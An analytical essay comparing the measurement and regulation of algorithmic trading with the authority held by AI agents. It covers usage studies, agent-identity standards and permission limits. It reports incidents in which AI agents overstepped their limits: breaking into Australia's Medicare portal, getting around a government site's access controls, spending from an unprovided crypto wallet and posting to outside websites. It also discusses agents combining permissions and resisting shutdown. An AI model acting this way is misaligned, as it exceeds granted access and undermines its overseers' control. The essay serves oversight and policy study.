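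The 2016 revision had problems of its own. It replaced the annual report with a certificate, although the Knight case had shown how little assurance a certificate can provide. It also selected firms partly by trading volume, which the CFTC admitted was a limited measure. The mutual fund company whose order helped trigger the 2010 crash would probably not have qualified, because it rarely traded E-minis in such quantities and reached the exchange through a broker.

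### Did limits have to wait for statistics?

The SEC relied on press estimates of HFT when it proposed the market-access rule, and better figures would hardly have changed the rule. Knight needed to know its own capital and the size of its customers' orders to set a sensible cap on SMARS. Citigroup's London desk could have copied a limit from New York. Price bands use recent prices, which exchanges already publish.

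Regulators needed data to decide which firms to cover. The CFTC's volume test cut the number of potential registrants from possibly thousands to about 120, and the agency could not have chosen a reasonable threshold without knowing how much different firms traded. Firms also need data to keep their limits up to date. Citigroup could have reviewed its 15 percent price control by checking how often it stopped orders and whether those orders were mistakes.

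The evidence is strongest for limits that nobody can override with a click, and for price bands for preventing absurd prices. It is weaker for warnings, certificates and human monitoring, each of which failed at Knight, Citigroup or both. Records can greatly shorten an investigation, though they can't stop a bad order. In 2010, for example, they helped the CFTC quickly identify the large E-mini seller. It is harder to say whether the CAT has been worth its cost, since much of its value depends on how well it would help explain the next crash.

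Limits at each firm would not have prevented the events of October 15, 2014, as far as anyone can tell. Dealers and trading firms were already protecting themselves, which is partly why the order book thinned. Officials could see this only after combining the different firms' records.

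## What is known about the authority AI agents hold today?

The most detailed public figures on AI agents come from a company that sells agents and chose what to measure. As of late 2026, those figures cover much more about how people use agents than about what the agents have permission to do. Officials who investigated the 2014 move in Treasuries could at least ask exchanges and trading platforms for their records.

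Many of the figures measure autonomy, which is how much an agent does without human direction or oversight. A shopping agent that may spend $10,000 without asking has wide authority, even if it checks with its owner before every purchase. An agent that works alone for an hour on a computer with no internet connection and nothing valuable on it has a lot of autonomy but little authority.

### Anthropic's study of February 2026

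The fullest study is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). Anthropic makes the Claude AI models and Claude Code, an agent that writes and edits software. The study uses two sets of records from late 2025 and early 2026.

The first set covers Claude Code, where Anthropic could follow a user's session from start to finish. The second is a random sample of 998,481 tool calls by agents that thousands of other companies had built on Claude. A tool call is a single action, such as running a program or sending a message. Anthropic can't reliably link these calls into sessions, so it analyzed each one separately. For privacy reasons, its researchers could not read customers' records, so they had Claude classify them.

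| Finding | What it measures |
|---|---|
| The median Claude Code turn lasted about 45 seconds | Autonomy |
| The 99.9th-percentile turn rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 in about three months | Autonomy |
| New users approved all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions, users with 750 sessions in over 40% | Authority, in part |
| New users interrupted about 5% of turns, experienced users about 9% | Autonomy |
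| Software engineering made up nearly 50% of tool calls | Use |
| 80% of tool calls came from agents that appeared to have a safeguard, such as restricted permissions or human approval | Authority, in part |
| 73% of tool calls appeared to have some human involvement | Autonomy |
| 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible | Use |

#### The longest turns

A turn runs from the moment Claude Code starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The 45-minute figure describes very unusual sessions, since it is the 99.9th percentile and only one turn in a thousand is longer. The 99.9th percentile rose smoothly between late September and early January, with no jumps when Anthropic released new models. Anthropic takes this as a sign that greater capability was not the only cause, and that users' growing trust and improvements to the product probably contributed. The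 longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, while the number of users was doubling.

Anthropic contrasts the length of these turns with an estimate from METR, an organization that tests AI models. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50 percent chance of completing software tasks that take a person nearly five hours. Anthropic concludes that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. It also warns against comparing the two figures directly, because METR's is the time a person would need and Anthropic's is the time Claude ran.

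Turn length is an imperfect measure of autonomy, since a faster model doing the same work will have shorter turns. It is a very poor measure of authority, because an agent can delete a database in a second, and Knight's router probably built up millions of dollars of unwanted shares within a few seconds.

#### Approving and interrupting

Automatic approval comes closest to delegated authority. By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action. A user who turns on full automatic approval lets it take any action available to it for the rest of the session.

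The percentages don't show how much the agent can access. One user might turn on automatic approval on a spare laptop that holds a hobby project, and another on a computer with access to a company's customer database, but the percentages count both equally. The rise with experience also has several possible causes. Users may come to trust the agent, or they may just get around to changing a default setting. People who reach 750 sessions also probably liked the tool more from the start than people who gave up after ten.

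Anthropic interprets experienced users' higher rate of interruptions as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary. This is plausible because someone who approves every action can refuse a bad one without interrupting. But Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also attempt harder tasks that need more correction. People can also interrupt only when they notice a problem. At Citigroup, the trader dismissed hundreds of warnings before the order went out, then took 14 minutes to cancel it.

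Claude Code also stopped on its own to ask questions, and did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In about 12 percent of its stops, it asked for missing passwords or other access, in effect asking for more authority.

#### How risky were the actions?

Anthropic had Claude score each tool call from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy, and averaged the scores for groups of similar actions. Most groups scored low on risk. Sending meeting reminders averaged 1.7 for risk and 7.6 for autonomy, while retrieving patients' medical records averaged 4.4 for risk and 3.2 for autonomy. The riskiest groups often involved security, money or medical information, though Anthropic thinks many of those actions were tests.

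Automated cryptocurrency trading scored 7.7 for autonomy but only 2.2 for risk. Anthropic could not tell whether any of the trades took place. The scores also don't show whether an agent could trade $50 or $5 million.

The sample consists of individual actions, so a coding agent that edits files 500 times counts 500 times as much as an agent that makes one bank transfer. Trading volume gives extra weight to intermediaries in the same way. In this sample, 0.8 percent of actions, or about 8,000, appeared irreversible.

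People appeared to be involved in 87 percent of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67 percent on the most complex. These figures may be too high, because Anthropic checked Claude's classifications and found that they sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none. They could also be too low, because a customer's staff may review an agent's work later, where Anthropic can't see it.

### Who makes the decisions?

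A second study, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), looks at about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Anthropic had a model list the meaningful decisions in each session and credit each one to the user or to Claude. Planning decisions covered what to do and what counted as finished. Execution decisions included which files to change and which commands to run.

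On average, people made about 70 percent of the planning decisions and 20 percent of the execution decisions. EU transaction reports similarly separate the decision to trade (field 57) from its execution (field 59). But Claude made about 30 percent of the planning decisions, whereas an execution algorithm never decides whether to sell.

In a typical session, a person gave about four instructions and Claude took around ten actions after each, for a total of about 40. Claude took about 16 actions per instruction when it made most of the planning decisions and about eight when the user kept control of execution. It took 12 actions per instruction for experts and five for novices.

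All of this measures autonomy. The count gives every decision equal weight, so naming a file could add as much to the total as choosing which database to change. It also doesn't show which decisions the user had ruled out in advance.

The study shows people using the agent for more consequential work. Sessions spent operating software, which includes deploying and configuring it, rose from 14 to 21 percent of the total over the seven months. Mistakes in this work can affect systems that other people depend on. The study leaves out non-interactive sessions, although Anthropic describes them as a substantial share of activity. Agents in those sessions run without a person taking part and may well have the widest authority.

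Both studies cover one company's customers, and most of the detail comes from a single coding product, Claude Code. Software is unusually easy to check by running it, so people may delegate differently in law or medicine. *AI Agent Autonomy*, from the newsletter jellyfishresearch, also measures turn length and human involvement. It uses a separate dataset, but its records of agents' activity come from Claude Code too.

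### Reading an agent's settings

An agent's code sets some of its limits, and an inspector can read them without running the agent. Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Measuring AI agent autonomy* on ten applications built with AutoGen, a free software framework for agents. One AutoGen setting determines whether an agent asks a person for input after every step, only when deciding whether to stop, or never. Another determines whether the agent runs code in a container, a sealed-off part of the computer.

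Three researchers scored each application as lower, middle or higher on five attributes. The last column shows their agreement, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement.

| Attribute | What the highest score means | Applications with that score | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Can run any code | 8 of 10 | 0.30 |
| Environment | Can reach the internet and the computer it runs on | 7 of 10 | 0.60 |
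| Orchestration | Agents can keep interacting without a set end | 3 of 10 | 0.67 |
| Human in the loop | Never consults the user | 7 of 10 | 0.65 |
| Observability | Keeps no logs | 0 of 10 | 0.47 |

Cihon and colleagues call this a measure of autonomy, but the scores for actions, environment and human involvement are close to a measure of authority. Unlike trading volume and turn length, these scores show what an agent could do without approval, even if it has never done it.

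The raters agreed least about actions, the attribute that matters most for authority. Developers can add their own tools or combine AutoGen with other software, which makes it hard to see everything an agent can do. It is also unclear how the scale should rank different approval requirements. Cihon and colleagues ask whether an agent that needs approval after trying several search tools has more autonomy than one that needs it after every mouse click. They think the answer may depend on which kinds of action need approval.

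Code also can't show what access a user gives an agent later. One customer might give a shopping agent a card with a $50 limit, while another gives the same agent a company's bank password. Inspectors also can't read a commercial agent's code without the company's cooperation, and trading firms strongly resisted opening their code to the CFTC. The ten applications were an early test of the method and are too few to show how much authority agents hold in general.

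### What incidents reveal

Failures also provide evidence, because they can show that an agent was able to do more than anyone intended. OpenAI began publishing such cases under a formal framework in September 2026, as Forlini reported in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (2026).

OpenAI had promised its framework for disclosing misalignment after outside researchers exposed an episode that it had not made public. The researchers had found about 17,000 posts on a little-used German wiki, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), and OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had written to outside websites.

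*OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had published 19 cases by October 16. Most happened in May or June, and the company discovered or disclosed them months later. In one, a model got around a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. In another, a model found a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it and made a payment.

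The wallet payment shows the difference between authority on paper and in practice. Nobody had authorized the model to spend that money, but nothing stopped it. Similarly, Knight's $2 million position limit could not stop orders from going out, because the firm had not connected the limit to them.

#### The Medicare portal

Another case involved Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened from documents released to parliament:

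| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June 19 | An internal OpenAI agent, asked to research medical spending, breaks into a Medicare statistics portal |
| By August 12 | OpenAI's security team documents the breach after reviewing billions of past runs |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare |
| September 11 | The agency's staff notice the email |
| September 15 | They confirm the weakness in the portal |

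The Australian government heard nothing about OpenAI's Medicare breach for 83 days, and the prime minister's office did not learn of it for another nine. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the direct implications minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

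The CFTC used account-level records to find the large E-mini seller within 12 days of the flash crash. Australian officials had no comparable record of what AI companies' agents were doing.

#### Why 19 cases are not a rate

The number of published cases depends heavily on how hard a company looks for them. In October, OpenAI added four cases from June, three of which it had discovered only in August or September. A company that never reviews old records could honestly report no incidents.

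There is also no suitable total to compare the 19 cases with. The billions of runs that OpenAI reviewed were evaluation and training runs, and Kanchwala notes in *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework* that the six September cases involved unreleased models. Both are therefore weak evidence of how often customers' agents exceed their authority. Incident counts also leave out authority that an agent holds but never misuses.

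### What official bodies collect

Australia's government plans to create an AI regulator that could penalize companies that do not "rapidly" report cybersecurity incidents or that refuse independent checks of their models. The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026) also covers the plan. Requiring companies to report breaches quickly would shorten delays like the one in the Medicare case, but the government would not learn from these reports what agents have permission to do when nothing goes wrong.

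The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor of AI incidents and hazards that draws on news articles. One entry, *US Lawmakers Demand SEC Oversight of AI Trading Agents* (2026), describes a letter from politicians worried about AI trading agents. A count of entries therefore reflects news coverage and concern as well as actual failures.

FINRA, the brokerage self-regulator, has surveyed its members about how they use generative AI. FINRA's *GenAI* reports that the most common use is summarizing documents and extracting information from them.

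FINRA staff have also talked to firms about agents. Ruppert's *Emerging Trend in GenAI* lists six types that firms are starting to explore, including agents that analyze markets, develop trading strategies and carry out trades. The list doesn't show how many firms have each type or how much an agent may trade.

Private surveys don't fill this gap. Wealth Professional's *AI agents can now trade your stocks* cites a Deloitte survey in which only 21 percent of technology and business leaders thought their organizations had mature governance for agents. The survey measures leaders' confidence in their controls, and Knight's managers had also believed their controls were adequate.

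All of these sources measure use, failures or opinions. A broker whose agent summarizes research and a broker whose agent can trade $100 million without approval could both truthfully answer "yes" to a survey that asks whether they use AI agents. Regulators still depend largely on figures that others choose to publish, as the SEC did with high-frequency trading before 2010.

### AI agents with brokerage accounts

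On May 27, 2026, the US broker Robinhood (2026) started letting customers connect AI agents of their choice to a trading account, at first only to trade shares. The account is separate from the customer's other investments, and the agent can use only the money in it. The customer gets an alert after every trade and can disconnect the agent at any time. Robinhood also offers a credit card for agents, with a spending limit and an option to approve each purchase.

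Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, opened customer accounts to AI assistants in June, and the German broker Scalable Capital has since done the same, according to The News International's *Your AI agent can now trade your money* (2026). The article describes limits that are becoming common, including caps on order size, bans on withdrawals and on trading with borrowed money, and a requirement for approval before an agent sells long-term holdings. Crowdfund Insider's *A New Era of Trading* reports that Webull, Public.com and eToro offer similar services and that Robinhood has extended its service to options.

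These limits are much closer to delegated authority than anything in the usage studies. If a customer puts $5,000 in a separate account and the agent buys shares without borrowing, it can lose at most $5,000. Robinhood knows the balance of every such account, so it could add them up to get a rough measure of how much money its customers have put under agents' control.

The balance limits the loss but not the amount of trading, since an agent can buy and sell the same $5,000 of shares repeatedly. With options or borrowed money, the balance may not limit the loss either. Separate limits on thousands of accounts don't prevent all the agents from selling the same share at once.

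Robinhood's terms state that it does not "control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit" the agents, and that customers take all the risk of their orders. The SEC's market-access rule still applies, but its checks on size and price would not catch a normal-sized order from an agent that misunderstood its instructions.

#### What regulators said

On December 9, 2025, FINRA discussed the risks of AI agents in its annual oversight report for the first time, according to Debevoise's *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). FINRA warned that an agent may act beyond the user's "actual or intended scope and authority", and that its reasoning may be hard to trace afterwards. It suggested that firms consider how to track and restrict agents' actions and involve people. The law firm Orrick (2026) summarized FINRA's follow-up observations in January. These documents refer firms to existing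 rules and don't set limits for agents.

In May, SEC Chairman Atkins compared AI to earlier inventions such as the ticker tape and the electronic order book (Atkins, 2026, *Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility*). He praised the SEC for letting electronic trading develop in the 1990s before building rules around it. He said firms remain responsible for the results of the tools they use, and that the SEC would not dictate which models they choose. He also warned that errors could spread very quickly if many firms adopt the same tools.

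The following month a group of House Democrats sent Atkins 13 questions about agents that trade for small investors. Foster and Sherman (2026), who led the group, asked whether the SEC had required or recommended transaction records or limits on funding, positions and order sizes. They also asked whether it had studied the risk that agents trained on similar data would make the same trades at the same time.

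They requested answers by July 31. *Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?*, a post on the personal blog elmerdata.ai (2026), reports finding no public response by August 13.

#### Would an "automated" tag identify them?

Suppose two investors own shares and worry that the market will fall. One uses an ordinary program that sells 40 shares of a company if the price drops below $29. The other tells an AI agent to reduce risk if the market becomes much more volatile. The agent has to decide what counts as much more volatile, which shares to sell, how many, and perhaps when to buy them back. FINRA draws the same distinction when it describes agents as acting without predefined rules.

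If the agent also decides to sell 40 shares, the two orders can look identical. On CME's futures market, both investors' systems would tag such orders N, for automated. The right tag would be less clear if the agent proposed the order and the investor tapped a button to send it. The same uncertainty exists with older programs. US share orders don't carry this tag.

The EU's transaction reports might show even less. They already don't distinguish a trade generated by a client's own program from one the client phoned in, and the rules would presumably treat a client's AI agent the same way. If an investment firm used an agent for its own trading, the report would include a code identifying the algorithm, as it would for a simple formula.

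Brokers can identify at least some agents. Robinhood, for example, gives them separate accounts and a dedicated connection. But an agent that logs in to an ordinary account with the customer's password and clicks the buttons could pass for a person. A separate tag for AI agents would not show how much each one is allowed to trade.

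## Which lessons carry over to AI agents, and where does the comparison fail?

Proposals for tracking AI agents already borrow from financial regulation. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell et al., 2024) suggests identifiers that show when an agent is involved in an interaction, real-time monitoring, and logs of what agents do. When discussing who should see this data, the paper cites the CFTC, which collects identifying information on large traders so it can add up their accounts at different brokers. The history of algorithmic trading supports some of these measures much better than others.

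### Marking actions where they enter a system

In 2014 ESMA estimated that high-frequency trading made up either 24 or 43 percent of the value traded. It had two estimates because nobody had marked the orders, so its researchers had to infer which firms or orders to count. On CME, where senders mark their orders, the CFTC could count automated trades directly. For AI agents, Chan and colleagues propose attaching an identifier to significant actions such as purchases. When an agent sends a request to another company's software, the identifier could be a short header on that request. Governments could then publish statistics on how much agents do in high-risk settings.

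Waiting to measure delegated authority would probably lose more information with AI agents than it did in trading. Exchange messages contain clues that an algorithm sent them, such as reactions too fast for a person. Many AI agents log in with their user's password, so the records show the user acting. In its *Response to NIST Request for Information* (2026), the OpenID Foundation, which writes login standards, describes private equity firms whose AI assistants use partners' logins to examine possible acquisitions, and insurers whose agents decide claims while logged in as human adjusters. Nobody could later work out from those records what share of the claims an agent had decided.

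Consumer services have a harder job than employers because they don't control their customers' agents. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 blog post from NIST, the US government's standards agency, says businesses may struggle to tell an agent from a human, especially if the customer has shared a password.

Owners therefore need a reason to declare their agents. In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) suggest that websites could let agents with an ID skip the puzzles meant to keep out bots, and could slow down those without one. Deutsche Börse's fee discount worked similarly. The mark would also need a clear definition. If an agent fills a shopping basket and a person clicks "buy", two shops could reasonably mark the purchase differently. CME's rules leave similar cases unclear.

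### Recording who decided

EU transaction reports separately identify the person or algorithm that decided to trade and the one that carried out the trade. An equivalent record for agents would have to cover longer chains of delegation. The OpenID Foundation describes a request that starts with a person and passes through a personal agent, a specialized agent and an agent run by an outside service. The service at the end may receive only the last agent's name.

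In the paper on IDs, Chan and colleagues propose linking each agent's ID to the agent that created it and to any agents it creates. In their example, a user's agent creates several others to make scam phone calls, and the police follow the links back to the user. They concede that the police could probably also find the user through internet providers' records, but it would take longer.

A NIST project would examine how to trace an action to an agent and then to the person who delegated the permission, according to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, held a session on tracing delegation at its latest meeting. Flanagan (2026) reports in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* that participants also discussed the more basic problem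 that existing identifiers don't always distinguish a piece of software from one running copy of it.

Even a complete chain may not settle who made a decision. Suppose a manager tells an agent to cut the company's software costs by 10 percent, and the agent cancels the backup service. The manager decided to save money, but the agent chose to do it by giving up the backups. Selling shares divides more neatly into whether to sell and how, yet EU firms still have wide freedom to choose who was "primarily responsible" for carrying out a trade. For agents, it would be safer to keep the original instruction and the steps that followed than to ask companies for a one-word answer about who decided.

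### Identifying large actors

The SEC gave each large trader an identification number because it could not easily link one trader's accounts at several brokers. Online services have a similar problem with AI agents. An agent usually gains access to a service with a token, a digital key that identifies the user or device. Chan and colleagues point out that such tokens don't identify an agent across services. If an agent malfunctions and floods discussion forums with messages, each forum can revoke the token it issued, but the agent can carry on elsewhere.

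A trading firm usually lasts for years, whereas an agent may exist for a few minutes. The paper on IDs proposes an ID for each "instance", roughly one user's chat session, but a user could break the link to that ID by copying the text into a new session. It therefore makes more sense to give a lasting number to the person or company behind the agents and tie each agent's identifier to it. NIST likewise wants agents to have their own identifiers and credentials, bound to the identity of whoever operates them.

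Deciding which actors are large is also harder with AI agents. The SEC could set its threshold in shares and dollars. A threshold for each agent would be easy to avoid, since an owner could split a $10 million transfer among 1,000 agents. A regulator would therefore have to add up the transfers made by all of an owner's agents. Chan and colleagues suggest that services could require IDs for large financial transactions, but recommend only limited experimentation for now. They warn that people could lend or fake IDs, and that relying on IDs too heavily could lead to innocent users being accused.

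The large-trader rule mostly affects professional firms, but agent IDs could be used to track anyone. Flanagan imagines a person whose agent looks for a cheap flight that accommodates a medical condition and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. If the agent used the same identifier with several companies, they could combine their records and learn all of this. Privacy is a good reason to require persistent identifiers only above a high threshold, as the SEC did.

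### Two agents, two rankings

None of these records shows how much an agent is allowed to do. Chan and colleagues propose attaching an "agent card" to the identifier that could list the agent's tools, permissions and intended scope. A framework from researchers at the Stanford Digital Economy Lab and elsewhere would let users restrict an agent's permissions while keeping a clear record of who is accountable. A company could use such limits to calculate the most each agent could spend.

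Suppose a company has two agents. Agent A buys office supplies and may make 10,000 purchases a month of up to $20 each. Agent B pays suppliers and may make 10 payments a month of up to $1 million each. An agent's maximum exposure is the number of actions it may take multiplied by the maximum size of each:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Actions a month | 10,000 | 10 |
| Cap on each | $20 | $1 million |
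| Share of both agents' actions | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| Maximum exposure a month | $200,000 | $10 million |
| Share of both agents' exposure | 2% | 98% |

Agent A takes 1,000 times as many actions as agent B, but agent B's maximum exposure is 50 times agent A's. Anthropic's sample of tool calls counts actions, so a sample like it would almost never include one of agent B's payments.

The $200,000 figure depends on limiting the number of purchases as well as their size, since many small actions can add up to a large loss, as they did at Knight.

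If agent A can also edit the purchasing system's settings, it can raise its own cap from $20 to $2,000, which increases its maximum exposure to $20 million, twice that of agent B. The edit is a single action and spends no money, so the risk would not have shown up in either ranking. An agent that can change permissions effectively has all the authority they control. NIST also warns that even a tightly restricted agent may gain more access by exploiting a weakness in the system or using login details that somebody forgot to delete.

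Two agents can also have more authority together than either has alone. The OpenID Foundation gives the example of one agent with access to email and another with access to financial systems. If the financial agent needs a manager's emailed approval to pay a new supplier, and the email agent can send email from the manager's account, together they could pay anyone. Their separate cards would not show this.

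Maximum exposure also doesn't measure how quickly losses can build up. If agent A spreads its purchases evenly over the month, it makes about 14 an hour, and a mistake that someone catches within an hour costs at most about $280. Agent B could send all ten payments before anyone looked. Some harms, such as deleting a database or reading patients' records, have no obvious price.

In one respect, agents could be easier to measure than trading programs. NIST describes newer standards that let a token carry specific permissions instead of broad access. If companies used these standards widely, their tokens would record the authority they delegate, which the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) for US shares doesn't do. Current practice falls well short of this. Members of the OpenID Foundation's working group have seen companies store agent tokens that stay valid for four months, although the group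 thinks most should expire within minutes.

### Keeping records before an incident

Brokers began reporting to the CAT ten years after the flash crash. With agents, much of the raw material for an audit trail already exists. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) points out that developers can design agents to record their activities automatically and in detail, which is much harder to do with people. A log might also include the reasoning an agent wrote out before it acted. This would give investigators a useful kind of lead that they did not have in 2010, though it may not reveal the real cause of an action.

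The company that runs a model may have agreed not to keep the logs. Chan and colleagues found that some cloud providers offered business customers this option to protect confidential information. Google's version deleted logs after 72 hours. OpenAI documented its agent's breach of Australia's Medicare portal from old runs, almost eight weeks after it happened. Under a 72-hour rule, the provider would no longer have had the logs of a customer's agent by then, although the website the agent visited might still have a record.

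Logging everything in detail is probably unnecessary. In the visibility paper, Chan and colleagues suggest keeping fuller logs for riskier activities and giving outsiders summaries or anonymous data unless they can show a need for more. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (2024) recommends that agencies work with developers early to study how agents behave.

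Incident reports and logs would work best together. Even if Australia's planned reporting rule had applied to the Medicare breach, officials trying to find out exactly what the agent did would still have depended on whatever records OpenAI and the portal happened to keep.

### Standards by late 2026

Most of these ideas remain proposals or drafts. On February 5, 2026, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) invited comments on a possible NIST project to apply existing identity standards to agents. NIST launched a broader AI Agent Standards Initiative twelve days later, according to the National Law Review's *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026). In August, NIST still described the identity project's online resource hub and publications as planned. On October 27, it published the second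 post in its blog series, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026).

Many other organizations are working on parts of the problem. *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards* (Flanagan, 2026) names eight that work on AI standards. It finds less direct duplication than one might expect between the two it examines closely, the IETF and the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C). *DIF and Vouched Advance Agentic Identity with KYA-OS* (Decentralized Identity Foundation, 2026) announced another framework, KYA-OS, short for "Know Your Agent Operating System". Doug Cossa, an intelligence official, acknowledged that the US government has no single system of its own for identifying agents across its agencies (PYMNTS, *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents*, 2026).

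Much of this work concerns identity, which is only part of what the trading precedent suggests recording. Flanagan notes that one learns "remarkably little" about whether to allow a request from knowing which software sent it. The trade press has also noticed that identifying an agent does not establish its authority (McConvey, 2026, *Agents are going rogue*).

### No exchange for agents

Regulators could eventually measure automated trading because exchanges already received the orders, counted them in standard units and knew which members had sent them. AI agents have no equivalent:

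| | Exchange trading | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Where actions arrive | Regulated trading venues | Websites, banks, company databases, other agents |
| Units | Shares, contracts and dollars | None in common |
| Who can take part | Licensed members, and clients through them | Anyone with an account or a downloaded model |
| Usual task | Buy or sell certain securities | Anything the instructions and tools allow |
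| Ways to stop or undo actions | Trading halts and canceled trades | Vary by service; sometimes none |

The difference is large but not absolute. About half of US share volume now trades away from the exchanges, and in 2014 officials had to combine data from several markets to study the sudden move in Treasuries. Conversely, the trading precedent works best where agents spend money, because they have to go through banks, card networks or brokers, which already record amounts in dollars and identify their customers.

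AI companies are another possible gateway. In the visibility paper, Chan and colleagues argue that deployers, the companies that run agents for users, can see agents' inputs and outputs, and that the most capable models are available only through them. But a deployer may not know that a customer's bank account has a $5,000 limit, and the bank may not know that an agent is using the account, so neither company's records alone would show the agent's full authority. People can also run downloaded models themselves. The paper suggests that cloud companies could watch for very large deployments of this kind, but they would miss a small one with access to a large bank account.

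Broad tasks make limits harder to write. A pension fund can tell an execution algorithm to sell one company's shares at $29 or more. A limit for an agent that manages a company's suppliers would have to cover payments, contracts, emails and files. An agent also takes in more kinds of information, including text written by an attacker to mislead it. Older trading programs could also be misled by false text. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) reports that in 2013 a false headline from a hacked Associated Press Twitter account cut share values by $136 billion within minutes, because automated systems acted on it.

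### Flash crashes as a warning about agents

Some research on AI agents uses the crash of May 6, 2010 as evidence about what could go wrong. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, treat it as a feedback loop in which each program's actions change the conditions the others respond to. They worry that such loops will be more common among fast-moving agents, because people can't react in time. They also worry that a few AI models may come to make decisions for a vast number of agents, which could then all act at once.

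The feedback loop fits the evidence from 2010 well, since intermediaries' reselling raised the volume that the mutual fund's program was following. That loop also needed an order with no price limit, so limits on individual programs still matter. The evidence that shared models are a risk is less direct. In 2010 trading firms used their own programs, yet many paused at the same moment because they saw the same falling prices. Agents using different models could therefore still behave alike, though a shared model would probably make matters worse.

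Hammond and colleagues suggest that regulators could require a group of agents to pause, or return to earlier strategies, when the group crosses some threshold. For the most important systems, they also raise the possibility of limiting how many agents interact or controlling when their models are updated. An exchange can make all its members pause, but it is unclear who could pause agents that deal with thousands of unrelated websites.

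A single platform or broker could do more. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* finds that trading agents from academic research lack several controls already mandatory for conventional algorithms. It recommends that simple rules outside the AI model freeze new orders when trouble starts. When many agents trade the same share, one that reaches its loss limit should stop trading but keep what it holds. This is sensible because forced sales could push other agents to their limits, much as stop-loss orders added to the selling in 2010.

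*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) points out that the trading programs in the 2010 crash were not AI agents. It predicts that agents will have more flexible ways to exploit a disturbance, and perhaps to cause one deliberately. The crash is no test of that prediction, because nobody has shown that any of the programs were trying to cause it.

### Did late measurement do any harm?

The trading history can be read as reassuring. The sudden price moves of May 2010 and October 2014 mostly reversed within half an hour, and trading became much cheaper for most investors while regulators had only rough estimates of high-frequency trading. On this view, markets adapted well to automation, and better statistics would have changed little.

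This argument is persuasive about the automated share of trading, because brokers and regulators could set limits without that figure. It is less persuasive about other records, since a combined audit trail would probably have shortened the investigation of the flash crash. Knowing before the crash which programs had no limits might also have helped, but only if a broker or regulator had acted on that information.

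Exchanges could stop trading and cancel trades, which may be impossible elsewhere, but these powers explain at most part of why the crashes stayed brief. Cancellations protected people who had sold at absurd prices, but they can't explain the 2010 rebound because the exchanges didn't agree on them until that evening. CME's five-second halt may have helped the E-mini recover, but in 2014 prices recovered even though the main Treasury bond platforms had no automatic halts.

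Prices probably also recovered because traders could profit from correcting them. If a $30 share falls to $20 for no good reason, people buy it expecting a gain, and their purchases push the price back up. Restoring a deleted database offers no similar profit, and nobody can make leaked medical records private again. Quick recoveries in markets are therefore weak evidence about whether damage done by agents elsewhere can be repaired quickly, even if halts mattered less than their supporters think.

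Agents have some equivalents of a trading halt. Chan and colleagues suggest pausing an unusually large transaction until the user approves it, as banks do when they suspect fraud. But NIST warns that too many such requests can lead people to click "allow" without reading, as the Citigroup trader did with 711 warnings. Stopping an agent completely may also require finding any agents it has created, and according to the visibility paper, there was no established way to do that in 2024. If a company depends on the agent for essential work, shutting it down can itself cause harm.

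### A small role in the economy

This history bears on the argument that misaligned AI systems, which pursue goals their developers and users did not intend, could do little damage while AI plays a limited role in the economy. According to this argument, they would control little money and few important systems, and people would have time to notice problems before giving AI more control.

Limiting a system's authority can prevent harm, as it did when Citigroup's systems blocked most of a mistaken order. But a system that handles a small share of activity can still have a lot of authority. Knight's router normally handled little more than 1 percent of US share trading, and the fund's sale in 2010 was about 3 percent of an average day's E-mini volume. In the invented company, agent B takes 0.1 percent of the actions but could spend $10 million a month.

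People would also probably not notice AI's growing role soon enough. Trading became automated through thousands of separate decisions, while the SEC took its estimates of high-frequency trading from newspapers. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) treats the flash crash as a precedent for gradual loss of control, because automated trading took years to spread and the collapse took minutes. "Loss of control" is a strong term for the crash, since markets recovered before the close. But firms that switched to manual trading that day found that people had already lost much of their ability to manage without the programs.

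Trading programs are also an easier test than a misaligned agent would be. Knight's router traded far beyond the firm's position limit, but it did not try to stay connected when staff shut it down. An agent may also be able to reach more than it is allowed to, as the Medicare breach showed. The argument from AI's limited role is therefore strongest for a system with few permissions, enforced by controls that it can't change or get around. Measuring AI's share of the economy would not identify these systems.
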